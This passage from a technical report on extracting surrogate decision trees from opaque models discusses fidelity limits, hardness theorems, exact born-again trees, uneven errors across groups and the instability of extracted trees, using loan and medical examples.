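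Much recent extraction work concerns policies, which are models that choose an action in each situation, as the elevator network did. When a tree copies a policy, one wrong move may lead it into a situation the original never meets, for which the tree has no examples. *SPOT* (2025) describes the classic remedy, DAgger, which lets the tree act, records the situations it reaches, and labels each one with the action the original would take. A successor called VIPER concentrates on the situations where the choice of action matters most, which produces smaller and more accurate trees. Trustee's practice of returning cases where the tree and the original disagree to the pool comes from this research.

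The trees in this work are often much larger than TREPAN's. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) extracted a tree with 100 leaves and a depth of 18 from a network that reroutes electricity in a power grid. The tree chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test situations, and counting a match anywhere in the top three raised agreement to 99.9%. A surrogate forest with 190,628 nodes reached only 63.3%, so a larger surrogate does not always match the network more closely. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) allowed up to 1,024 leaves. Its trees performed about as well as the networks they copied on most tasks, but much worse on two simulated walking robots, probably because even 1,024 leaves were too few.

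Size matters less when no person has to read the tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) grew trees with about 1,800 questions at depth 15 and 4,200 at depth 20, each from 100,000 labelled situations, so that software could check the policies. Fidelity can also matter less when the aim is a good player rather than an explanation. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a tree extracted from an agent for the video game *RoadRunner* outscored the agent while agreeing with only 54.7% of its moves. Such a tree may be worth using in place of the agent, but it does little to explain the agent's moves.

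## Why a small tree cannot always reproduce a complex model

A surrogate tree can disagree with its model because no tree of readable size matches the model, or because such a tree exists but the extraction algorithm failed to find it. Better algorithms and more queries help only if a matching tree of readable size exists. If none does, the bank has to choose between a larger tree and a less exact one.

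### A loan rule with a slanted boundary

Suppose a bank's model grants a loan whenever income plus savings exceeds 1, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. If we plot applicants as points in a square, with income on the horizontal axis and savings on the vertical axis, the boundary between "deny" and "grant" is the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, so it can only divide the square with vertical and horizontal lines and has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

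The simplest staircase divides the square into $m$ columns of equal width and gives each column one savings threshold, at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the column. That takes two leaves per column, or $2m$ in total. Within each column, tree and model disagree on two small triangles, whose short sides have length $1/(2m)$. Each triangle has an area of $1/(8m^2)$, so if applicants are spread evenly over the square,

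$$1-\text{fidelity} = m\cdot 2\cdot\frac{1}{8m^2}=\frac{1}{4m}$$

A tree with four columns has 8 leaves and a fidelity of 93.75%. Reaching 99% takes 50 leaves, 99.9% takes 500, and no finite tree reaches 100%.

No other arrangement of the same number of leaves would do better. Each leaf is a rectangle, so if the diagonal crosses it over a horizontal distance $d$, the leaf contains a triangle of area at least $d^2/2$ on each side of the line. Whichever decision the leaf gives, it is wrong on at least that much area. These distances add up to 1 over all $L$ leaves, so the sum of their squares is smallest, at $1/L$, when they are all equal. A tree with $L$ leaves therefore disagrees with the model on at least $1/(2L)$ of cases, which is the rate the columns achieve.

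Additional inputs increase the number of leaves the tree needs. Suppose the rule also counts home equity and requires a total above 1.5. A tree that divides the income-savings square into a 25-by-25 grid, with one home-equity threshold per cell where needed, again has about 99% fidelity, but it has roughly 1,000 leaves instead of 50.

All these figures assume that applicants are evenly spread. The eight-leaf tree errs only on applicants whose total is within 0.125 of the cutoff, so if very few have such a total, its fidelity is close to 100%.

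A tree that could test whether income plus savings is above 1 would need only two leaves. Di Teodoro, Monaci and Palagi (2024), in *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability*, build surrogates for forests from such slanted tests, each of which compares a weighted sum of inputs with a threshold. They limit the surrogate to the depth of the forest's own trees and penalise tests that use inputs the forest rarely uses. They also accept that slanted tests are harder to interpret. A loan officer might add income and savings anyway, but few people could reason about 0.31 times income minus 0.08 times age plus 0.52 times savings. As with TREPAN's combined tests, the tree is shorter but its individual tests are harder to read.

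### Parity and connecting flights

The staircase gets steadily better as it grows, but for some models a tree gains nothing until it is almost complete. The standard example is parity, which is "yes" when an odd number of yes/no inputs are "yes". With ten inputs and every combination equally likely, a leaf whose route tests nine or fewer inputs is right exactly half the time, because changing any untested input flips the answer. Every tree with a depth below 10 therefore has a fidelity of 50%, even one with 512 leaves. To reach 90%, a tree must test all ten inputs for at least 820 of the 1,024 combinations.

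Tasks more ordinary than parity can have the same problem. *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (Le and Weber, 2026) considers the task of deciding whether a path of at most two steps connects two points in a network. With 20 airports, for example, the task could be to decide whether a traveller can get from the first to the last with at most one stop. The inputs state whether each pair of airports has a direct flight. A short program can check for a direct flight between the first and last airports and then check each of the 18 possible stopovers. Le and Weber prove that the size of a decision tree for this task must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of airports.

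There are $2^{18}$ timetables with no direct flight from first to last and exactly one of the two necessary flights at each stopover. The correct answer for all of them is "no". Any two of them differ at some stopover, so if both reached the same leaf, the path to it could not test for either flight there. A timetable with both flights at that stopover, but otherwise identical to one of the two, would then reach the same leaf and wrongly get "no". Each of the original timetables therefore needs its own leaf, so the tree must have at least 262,144 leaves.

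A tree can still have high fidelity on this task without explaining how the program works. If each direct flight exists with a probability of one half, the answer is "no" only when the direct flight is missing and all 18 stopovers fail, which has a probability of $\tfrac12\,(3/4)^{18}$, or about 0.3%. A tree with a single leaf that always answers "yes" therefore has a fidelity of about 99.7%.

### Merging a forest into one tree

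A single tree can always reproduce a forest exactly. One can build it by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on. Each leaf of the final tree then corresponds to one leaf from every tree in the forest, and those leaves determine the forest's vote.

Komusiewicz, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *On Computing Optimal Tree Ensembles*, work out how large the merged tree can get. They count size in cuts, meaning questions, of which a tree has one fewer than it has leaves. Merging $\ell$ trees with at most $s$ cuts each gives a tree with at most

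$$(s+1)^{\ell}-1$$

cuts. Two trees with three cuts each make one tree with at most 15. For 100 trees with seven cuts each, the limit is about $2\times10^{90}$.

Much of a merged tree is usually redundant, because the copies repeat questions that the tree has already asked higher up. But Komusiewicz and colleagues also prove that for some data the size of the single tree has to grow exponentially with the number of trees in the forest. For any odd $\ell$ and $s$, they construct a data set that a forest of this size classifies correctly, while a single tree that does so needs at least

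$$\frac{(s+1)^{\ell}}{\ell\,\big(\frac{s+1}{2}\big)^{(\ell-1)/2}}-1$$

cuts. With nine trees of three cuts each, the forest has 27 cuts and the single tree needs at least 1,820.

Komusiewicz and colleagues' construction for this case has nine inputs, each a whole number from 1 to 4. Each tree in the forest uses three cuts to tell apart the four values of one input, then votes "even" or "odd". The data set consists of all combinations where the vote is five to four. If a leaf of a single tree outputs "even" for one of these combinations, changing any of the five even numbers to a neighbouring number would reverse the result, so the route to that leaf must fix all five exactly. Each of the other four inputs can take either of two odd values, so the leaf covers at most $2^4=16$ combinations. The data set has 129,024 combinations, so the tree needs at least 8,064 leaves. (The general formula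 gives a lower figure because its proof rounds the number of combinations down.) The true minimum may be higher, since the upper bound is 262,143 cuts. Komusiewicz and colleagues call the gap between the two bounds considerable and expect that the lower one can be raised.

An inexact copy can be far smaller. A tree that tests the first two inputs, and a third only if those two disagree, needs 40 leaves. But it matches the forest's output only 71% of the time if all values of the nine inputs are equally likely.

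### The smallest exact trees for real data

These constructions show how large the growth in tree size can be, but it may be smaller for forests trained on real data. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, tested this by computing the smallest single tree that gives the same decision as a forest on every possible input. They call it a born-again tree, after the older procedure described in the previous section, which produced only approximate copies.

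The method relies on the fact that a forest contains a limited number of thresholds. Together they divide the space of inputs into boxes, and within each box the forest's decision never changes, so the smallest tree needs no other thresholds. Let $\Lambda(B)$ be the fewest leaves that can reproduce the forest within a region $B$ made up of such boxes. If the forest gives one decision throughout $B$, then $\Lambda(B)=1$. Otherwise the program tries every threshold that cuts $B$ into two parts and keeps the best:

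$$\Lambda(B)=\min_{\text{cuts}}\big[\Lambda(B_{\text{left}})+\Lambda(B_{\text{right}})\big]$$

The same regions come up repeatedly, so the program stores each result and reuses it. But nine inputs with nine thresholds each give a billion boxes and about $4.6\times10^{15}$ regions, so the program has to avoid examining most of them.

Vidal and colleagues used six data sets on which forests predicted better than a single CART tree. They trained ten forests on each data set, with ten trees per forest and a depth of at most three. Finding the tree with the fewest leaves took 23 minutes on average for the breast cancer data and less than 20 seconds for each of the others. The table gives average numbers of leaves. The last column is for the exact tree after a pruning step described below.

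| Data set | Cases | Forest | Smallest exact tree | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 683 | 61.1 | 890.1 | 23.1 |
| Seeds | 210 | 55.7 | 214.6 | 14.2 |
| Pima diabetes | 768 | 53.7 | 169.7 | 30.7 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 10,459 | 47.3 | 39.2 | 12.0 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 6,907 | 46.7 | 37.1 | 11.4 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 17,898 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 |

For breast cancer, the single tree has nearly 15 times as many leaves as the forest. But on COMPAS, FICO and HTRU2, the single tree is smaller than the forest and gives the same prediction for every possible input. These three cases contradict the claim that a single tree must be either inexact or much larger than the forest.

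The three data sets with small exact trees are also the three with the most cases, and the two facts may be related. In a separate experiment on the FICO data, Vidal and colleagues found that forests trained on more cases were quicker to convert, which they attribute to the trees in such forests being more alike and using fewer distinct thresholds. But six data sets that also differ in many other ways are not enough to establish that more cases lead to smaller exact trees. Tree size also varied widely between forests trained on different parts of the same data, from 321 to 1,717 leaves for breast cancer.

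These were small forests, and the exact trees for larger, deeper ones could be much bigger. They would also be harder to compute, because the running time grew exponentially with the number of inputs. Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that guarantees an exact tree, but not the smallest one. On the six data sets, it took an average of 0.28 seconds instead of 234, and its trees had about 20% more leaves.

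### Exact only where there are data

The breast cancer tree needs 890 leaves to reproduce a forest with 61 leaves, largely because an exact tree has to match the forest even on inputs that never occur. Vidal and colleagues give the example of a patient recorded as both male and pregnant. The forest still returns a decision for this patient, which may depend on accidental details of the forest's trees, and the exact tree needs extra splits to reproduce it.

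Vidal and colleagues therefore prune the tree from the bottom up, removing any question that sends all the training cases reaching it down the same branch. The pruned tree still agrees with the forest on every training case, but it is no longer guaranteed to agree on other inputs. For the breast cancer data, pruning reduces the smallest exact tree from 890 leaves to 23. Their main results start from the exact tree with the least depth, which has 2,279 leaves before pruning and 36 afterwards.

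The 36-leaf trees classified 94.6% of new breast cancer cases correctly, compared with 95.3% for the forests. On the other data sets, pruning hardly affected accuracy. However, accuracy does not measure fidelity, which is how often a tree agrees with its forest. On the diabetes data, the pruned trees were slightly more accurate than the forests, at 75.0% against 74.6%, so the two must have disagreed about some patients. On COMPAS, both were right 66.0% of the time, which could mean that they always agreed or that their disagreements cancelled out. The pruned trees probably match their forests on most realistic cases, but a bank or hospital would want to measure this directly.

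For these forests, an exact tree is large mostly because it covers regions without data. Pruning those regions would not remove the staircase's errors, because they lie along a boundary where real applicants may well be.

### Small trees that are hard to find

CART, the usual algorithm for fitting trees, can miss a small tree that matches the model perfectly. Suppose a model has 100 yes/no inputs and outputs "yes" when exactly one of inputs 17 and 62 is "yes". A tree with four leaves reproduces it. But CART chooses one split at a time, picking the one that best separates the model's "yes" and "no" outputs. If all input combinations are equally likely, splitting on input 17 alone leaves both groups evenly divided between "yes" and "no". The same is true of input 62 and the 98 irrelevant inputs, so CART's first choice depends on chance patterns in the sample.

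Anyone who can query the model can do better by changing inputs and checking whether the output changes. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) applies an earlier result to models that depend on only $k$ of their $d$ yes/no inputs. With queries, the number of model evaluations grows roughly as $k\log d+2^k$. Researchers widely believe that learning from noisy examples alone takes work that grows at least as fast as $d^k$. With ten relevant inputs out of 100, that is on the order of a thousand evaluations compared with $10^{20}$ steps.

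Even with queries, some small trees are hard to find. Several of the relevant problems are NP-hard, which means that a fast method for solving them in all cases would also yield fast methods for many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest exact tree for a forest is NP-hard. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a forest. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of $k$ clauses, such as "A or B or not C". For each clause, the forest has a small tree that votes "true" if the clause is satisfied, and it has another $k-1$ trees that always vote "false". With three clauses there are five votes, so "true" wins only if all three clauses are satisfied. If the puzzle has no solution, the forest outputs "false" for every input and the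 smallest exact tree is a single leaf. Even checking whether that one leaf matches the forest would solve the puzzle, so checking equivalence is NP-hard too.

The difficulty comes from the vote among the trees. Two single trees are easy to compare, because a program can check every pair of leaves from the two trees for a pair that overlaps but gives different decisions. *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence* (McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the time for this grows only with the square of the number of leaves. But finding the smallest version of even one given tree is NP-hard. McTavish and colleagues still solved this problem for the small trees in many shallow AdaBoost ensembles, which are weighted votes of such trees, and removed more than 15% of the leaves without changing any output.

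### Hard even for an approximate copy

A bank doesn't need an exact copy, so a result about approximate copies matters more. *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) studies a problem that closely resembles building a surrogate. An algorithm can query the model on any input and draw realistic inputs from the distribution $D$. Some tree with $s$ questions is guaranteed to reproduce the model perfectly, but the algorithm only has to return a tree of the same size that agrees with the model on all but a small, fixed share of inputs from $D$. The paper proves that this task is NP-hard.

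A map of towns and roads illustrates the core of their proof. The model receives a list of marked towns and answers "yes" only if they are exactly the two ends of one road. A tree that reproduces this model has a route on which every town it asks about is unmarked. This route must ask about at least one end of every road. If it skipped both ends of some road, an empty list and a list of just those two towns would reach the same leaf, although they need different answers. Finding the smallest set of towns that includes at least one end of every road is a well-known NP-hard problem. Koch and colleagues modify the model so that the size of this set largely determines the size of the whole tree. They then concentrate $D$ on the lists that force a tree to be large, so that a smaller tree would make too many errors.

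The result holds even if the algorithm receives the model written out as a decision tree, so access to the model's internals would not remove the difficulty. In *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning* (2024), the same three researchers show that the problem also remains NP-hard if the tree may be larger than necessary by any fixed factor, such as two. They start from cases where it is hard to tell whether the smallest tree has $s$ leaves or slightly more, and combine $r$ copies of the model through parity. This raises the ratio between the two sizes to the power $r$, so a difference of 1% becomes a factor of two after about 70 copies.

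These theorems concern the worst case. They imply that no fast algorithm succeeds for every model and every distribution, unless many other problems thought to be hard are easy. A bank's loan model may not be one of the hard cases, and the difficulty depends heavily on the distribution of inputs. Koch and colleagues point out that if every combination of yes/no inputs is equally likely, an algorithm from 2022 finds a tree of the right size in time that grows only slightly faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

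One reason is that long routes hardly matter under such an even distribution. Each question halves the number of inputs that continue along a route, so if a tree has $s$ leaves, cutting off every route after $t$ questions changes the answer for at most $s/2^t$ of inputs. For a tree with 50 leaves and a limit of 13 questions, that is 0.6%. Real applicants are not spread out so evenly, and a large share of them may follow a long route. But nobody has chosen them to defeat the algorithm, so practical cases probably fall between these two extremes.

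The task is harder for someone who has only a record of past decisions and cannot query the model. Vardi (2026), in *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE*, proves that no efficient method can learn all small trees from random examples alone, even if the method can output something other than a tree. The proof assumes that a problem widely used in modern cryptography is as hard as cryptographers believe. Access to the model could therefore help an outside auditor more than a longer record of past decisions.

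### Reading a tree out of a network's internals

Boix-Adserà asks whether it helps to use the inside of a network as well as its answers. In this framework, which extends a standard theory of learning, a distillation algorithm receives the complete model $f$ and a sample of inputs from $D$. With high probability, it must return a simple model $g$ for which

$$P_{x\sim D}\,[\,g(x)\ne f(x)\,]\le\epsilon$$

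In this report's terms, $g$ must have a fidelity of at least $1-\epsilon$. Boix-Adserà proves that an algorithm can efficiently produce such a $g$ for a network that behaves exactly like some small tree, if the network's internal features meet a condition.

The condition concerns the routes through that tree. Let $\varphi(x)$ be the list of outputs of all the network's units for an input $x$. For each route $S$ from the top of the tree to any point in it, there must be a list of weights $w_S$, of limited size, such that

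$$w_S\cdot\varphi(x)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ meets every condition along } S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a tree splits applicants first by whether they are clerks and then by whether they are 25 or younger, one of its routes contains only young clerks. Some weighted sum of the network's units must equal 1 for those applicants and 0 for everyone else. Many experiments have found that trained networks represent meaningful features in this linear way, but that does not guarantee that a network represents the routes of a particular tree this way.

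The algorithm uses the condition to search for the tree from the top down:

1. It lists all routes with one condition and tests each by fitting weights to the network's units on sample inputs.
2. It extends every route that passes by one more condition, in all possible ways, and tests the longer routes.
3. When the routes are long enough, it assembles the ones that passed into the tree with the highest fidelity.

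The search stays manageable because, as Boix-Adserà proves, a network's units cannot represent too many different routes with weights of limited size. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only as a fixed power of quantities such as the number of inputs, units and leaves. For other distributions, it can also grow exponentially with the tree's depth. This is not a serious problem for a balanced tree, which needs a depth of only 6 for 64 leaves, but it would be for a lopsided one like the power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds, which has 100 leaves and a depth of 18.

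To test the method, Boix-Adserà generated five random trees of each depth from two to five over 100 yes/no inputs, trained a network to imitate each tree, and tried to recover the tree from the network. At depth five, when the algorithm kept the 1,000 most promising routes at each step, fidelity rounded to 1.00 for four of the trees and 0.97 for the fifth. It tested about 540,000 of the 2.5 billion possible routes. When it kept only ten routes at each step, fidelity fell to between 0.69 and 0.81.

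This is good evidence that a network's internals can reveal a small tree when one exists. But the method needs those internals, so it is model-specific and cannot be used on a forest or on a network that a bank reaches only through a vendor's interface. Each network in the experiments had also learned from a small tree, so there was certain to be one to find. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks often learn functions that no small tree computes. A network trained on the rule about income plus savings might well represent the sum directly in one of its units, but any ordinary tree extracted from it would still be a staircase. Boix-Adserà suggests that the same approach could extract other kinds of simple model, which would suit such a network better.

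## What a surrogate tree's agreement score hides

A bank that cannot find an exact tree small enough to read has to use an approximate one, perhaps with 90% fidelity. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that this is not good enough when a decision can seriously harm someone. Rudin says explanations "must be wrong", because one that matched the model everywhere could replace it. A tree with 90% fidelity is wrong about one in ten of the model's decisions, and someone who reads only the tree cannot tell which ones.

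This argument also applies to trees that reproduce a forest exactly. Vidal and colleagues' exact trees for the FICO credit forests had about 39 leaves on average, so a bank with such a forest could replace it with the tree.

Not knowing which of the tree's decisions are wrong is less of a problem for people who can run both models. If the bank refused the clerk but the tree's answer for the same application is "grant", the tree's explanation of the refusal is false, and the bank can withhold it. The clerk can't make this comparison when using the tree to decide whether to apply.

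Rudin also concludes that people who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the model either. This step is less convincing, because a bank can compare its model's predictions with actual repayments without explaining the predictions. But a record of accurate predictions does not help a loan officer justify a particular refusal.

### What an approximation is good for

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that scientists have never demanded strict fidelity to the truth. They regularly use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions in a theory or model. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it predicts the pressure in a bicycle tyre well.

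Oh (2024) defends approximations on similar grounds in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, but adds that users must know where and how the explanation departs from the model. Engineers, for example, know that the ideal gas law fails at very high pressures. A bank that knows only that its surrogate tree has 90% fidelity doesn't know where or how the tree departs from the model, so the score alone doesn't meet Oh's standard.

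The two sides also have different uses in mind. Rudin writes mainly about bail, parole and medical care, where someone has to live with the decision. Oh's defence covers scientific research, where an explanation suggests an idea that researchers then test. In Oh's main example, explanations of networks that analysed pancreas tissue drew attention to fat cells near the hormone-producing islets. Researchers measured the distances between these cells and the islets and found them significantly shorter in people with type 2 diabetes. A surrogate tree could suggest a hypothesis in the same way, though the explanations in this example were not trees. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* argues that very simple global surrogates can give non-experts an overview of which inputs matter most and what effect they have.

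The two sides' main disagreement is about debugging. Rudin objects that developers with a surrogate have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. The network-security cases suggest that the extra work can be worthwhile, since Trustee's trees led researchers to serious faults even where the model did not follow the tree's rules. Developers lose only some time to a false lead because they go on to test the model itself, whereas a customer given a false reason for a refusal usually cannot test the model.

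### Fidelity for each leaf

One way to warn readers is to report fidelity separately for each leaf. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) defines a leaf's fidelity as the estimated probability that the opaque model gives the same output as the leaf. Suppose a tree has four leaves, each covering a quarter of applicants, with fidelities of 99%, 98%, 97% and 66%. The average is 90%, but the first three rules nearly always match the model, while the fourth disagrees with it for about one in three of the applicants it covers. A bank could rely on the first three rules to describe the model and investigate the fourth.

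Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, built a tool for model developers on the same principle. It extracts if-then rules from a model and measures each rule's fidelity on the cases it covers. Developers choose how faithful and how long the rules should be and how many cases they should cover, so they can trade coverage for fidelity. That seems sensible for debugging, since a gap in the rules is easier to notice than a wrong rule.

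Measuring fidelity leaf by leaf requires enough test cases in every leaf. If a leaf contains 12 test cases and the model agrees with it on all of them, its true fidelity could still be as low as 78% (at 95% confidence). The bank can narrow this range by generating more applicants for that leaf and querying the model. Even then, if a leaf's fidelity is 66%, the bank cannot tell from that figure which third of the applicants in the leaf have the wrong explanation.

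### Errors that fall on one group

The errors may also fall mostly on one group of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, looked for this in four data sets. On each, they trained a neural network and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. They then trained two global surrogates to explain each model, a small decision tree and a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input.

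If $F$ is a surrogate's overall fidelity and $F_j$ its fidelity for group $j$, the shortfall of the worst-served group is

$$\max_j\,(F-F_j)$$

The table gives this shortfall in percentage points for each surrogate of the logistic regression (LR) and the neural network (NN).

| People in the data | Prediction | Groups | Tree, LR | Tree, NN | GAM, LR | GAM, NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48,842 adults | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
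| 20,427 law students | Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 3.7 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 13.5 |
| 21,139 intensive-care patients | Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 6,150 defendants | Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The shortfalls range from 0 to 13.5 points, but only two exceed four points, both for the network trained on law students. Large shortfalls are therefore not typical of these data, but they matter where they occur. A tree with an overall fidelity of 95% and a shortfall of 11.5 points would misdescribe one decision in 20 overall but about one in six for the worst-served group.

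A small shortfall can accompany a larger difference between groups when the worst-served group is large, because that group pulls the average towards its own fidelity. The income model's tree had a shortfall of 1.5 points, but its fidelity differed by 4.5 points between men and women. With two groups, the shortfall equals the difference multiplied by the better-served group's share of the people. That share must have been about a third, so the tree was less faithful for the majority. Balagopalan and colleagues also report that the worst-served group is not always the minority.

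Giving smaller groups more weight when training the trees did not reliably narrow the gaps between groups. With the logistic regression for intensive-care patients, the gap grew substantially. Training the law-school network to treat groups more equally reduced the tree's average gap from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but made the network a worse predictor. LIME, which explains decisions one at a time, had a similar problem, with a shortfall of 21.4 points on the original law-school network.

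Uneven errors can mislead an auditor who reads the tree to check whether the model is fair. If the bank's model treats men and women alike but the tree's errors are mostly false refusals of women, the auditor will find discrimination that is not in the model. Research has also shown that a surrogate can be accurate on average and still make a biased model look fair.

### The same decisions for different reasons

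Even a tree that agrees with the model for every group may use different inputs. In *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024) therefore distinguish external from internal fidelity. External fidelity is agreement between outputs, which the scores discussed so far measure. Internal fidelity, which corresponds to faithfulness, is the degree to which the surrogate reaches its decisions in the same way as the model.

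A surrogate tree can often agree with a model while splitting on a feature the model ignores. Take the rule from the previous section, which grants a loan whenever income plus savings exceeds 1, and suppose applicants are again evenly spread, so the model grants half of the loans. The model ignores home ownership, but suppose 90% of successful applicants own their home, compared with 10% of the others. A tree with only one split matches the model 75% of the time if it splits on whether income exceeds 0.5, and 90% of the time if it splits on home ownership. CART would choose home ownership, because that split lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.18, while the best income split lowers it only to 0.375.

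The resulting tree has a fidelity of 90% but contains none of the inputs that the model uses. The model would still refuse a tenant who inherited a house if their income and savings stayed the same. This mismatch is partly due to the limit on the tree's size. A larger tree could approximate the diagonal boundary with splits on income and savings, but in a small tree a split is better used on a single well-correlated substitute.

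Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that this surrogate depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. ProPublica accused COMPAS of the same dependence. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Its scores seem to depend nonlinearly on its inputs, and race is correlated with both age and criminal history, so a linear surrogate could use race to make up for nonlinear effects that it cannot represent.

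Differences in scores between groups matter whatever their cause, but the surrogate alone cannot establish that cause. Rudin therefore proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The home-ownership tree is a good summary, since most tenants are refused, but it becomes misleading when the bank presents home ownership as the reason for refusals.

Bonasera and Carrizosa describe a common check on internal fidelity, which ranks the inputs by importance in both models and compares the rankings using Kendall's τ. Suppose the model ranks income first, followed by savings, age and home ownership, while a larger version of the tree puts home ownership first and keeps the others in order. Three of the six pairs are in the same order and three are reversed, so τ is 0 even if fidelity is well above 90%. Bonasera and Carrizosa acknowledge that importance rankings can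 be misleading when inputs are correlated. The check is therefore least reliable when a tree is most likely to substitute one input for another. A more direct test is to change only the applicant's home ownership and run the model again.

### Many trees with the same score

Correlated inputs also make trees unstable. If two questions separate the model's decisions almost equally well, chance differences in the sample determine which one CART uses, and every question below it may change too. A bank that repeated the extraction could get a different tree with nearly the same fidelity.

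Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, ask how many cases it takes to make the choice repeatable. Their method creates artificial cases by making small random changes to real ones, then has a random forest label them. At each node, it estimates the probability that a new sample would lead to a different question. If that probability is too high, the method generates more cases. For two competing questions, the number of cases required is roughly

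$$n\ge\frac{2z^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference between the two questions' reductions in impurity, $\sigma^2$ describes how much the estimate of that difference varies from case to case, and $z$ depends on the risk one accepts (1.28 for a risk of 10%). Because $\Delta$ is squared in the denominator, a smaller difference requires many more cases. If 8,000 cases are enough to separate two questions whose reductions differ by 0.01, separating two whose reductions differ by 0.001 takes 800,000.

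In a simulation with five inputs, Zhou and colleagues extracted a tree from the same forest 100 times. They got the same tree every time only when they allowed up to a million cases per question. The trees agreed with the forest about 95% of the time on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 to a million cases hardly changed this, so the agreement score did not reveal the instability.

They then used forests trained on eight real data sets, with a limit of 500,000 cases per question. For comparison, they grew trees from a single fixed sample nine times the size of the training data. The trees had up to 31 questions, and both kinds agreed with the forest in roughly 80% of cases.

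| Data set | Different trees in 100 runs, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 runs, up to 500,000 cases per question | Runs that gave the commonest tree, up to 500,000 cases per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression screening | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Climate-model crashes | 100 | 4 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Fetal heart recordings | 100 | 9 | 68 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Abalone | 93 | 14 | 26 |
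| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

With a fixed sample, nearly every run gave a new tree on most data sets. These counts overstate the disagreement, because Zhou and colleagues treat two trees as different even if they split on the same inputs at slightly different thresholds. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation (2022)* avoids this by comparing only which inputs a tree uses and where in the tree it uses them. On breast cancer data, its most common small tree still appeared in only 11% of runs without a method for stabilising the choice of splits. With such a method and up to 100,000 cases, the figure rose to 94%.

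Some of the remaining differences may be harmless. The most common breast cancer tree started with the largest radius of the cell nuclei, and another started with the largest perimeter. Both measure size, so a doctor would learn much the same from either tree. If one loan tree started with income and another with home ownership, the difference would be more troubling, because the trees would suggest different reasons for a refusal and different remedies.

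A tree with many questions is hard to reproduce exactly, even when each question is fairly reliable. If each of 31 questions independently has a 95% chance of coming out the same, the whole tree has a 20% chance of doing so. The first few questions are more trustworthy than the last few, but an individual applicant's rule includes both.

How much instability matters also depends on how the tree is used. Zhou and colleagues reduced an 88-question depression survey to a tree that needs at most five answers from each patient and agrees with the original forest 90% of the time. A clinic that replaces the forest with this tree can use the tree to explain its results, even if chance helped determine the questions, but that explanation is harder to justify if the clinic still uses the forest. A tree can also be repeatable without being faithful to the model. In the loan example, CART would choose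 home ownership every time if it had enough cases. Zhou and colleagues also kept the forest fixed, so their figures do not measure how much the tree would change if someone retrained the forest on new data.

### What a small disagreement can contain

A bank usually chooses an opaque model because it predicts better than a simple one. A surrogate can match most of the opaque model's outputs and still be no more accurate than the simple model. If the opaque model is right 90% of the time and the simple model 85%, a tree that agrees with the opaque model 95% of the time may also be right only 85% of the time.

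Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found something similar with linear surrogates, which predict a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. When outputs are numbers, exact agreement is rare, so Eshbaugh measures fidelity by the share of variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces:

$$\lambda = 1-\frac{\mathbb E\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The agreement score, or fidelity, is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a surrogate that always predicts the network's average output. On data about medical insurance costs, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.92. On a similar score for predicting the true costs, the network scored 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78, and the surrogate scored 0.67. The surrogate was a close copy of the network by most standards, but it predicted the true costs less accurately than the linear model.

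Surprisingly, the surrogate did worse than the other linear model. If a network predicts costs well, its best linear approximation should be close to the best linear approximation to the costs. For exact fits tested on the same cases, a gap of 0.11 would mean that a linear correction could remove most of the network's remaining error of 0.13. The fitting method or the choice of test cases may therefore explain part of the result.

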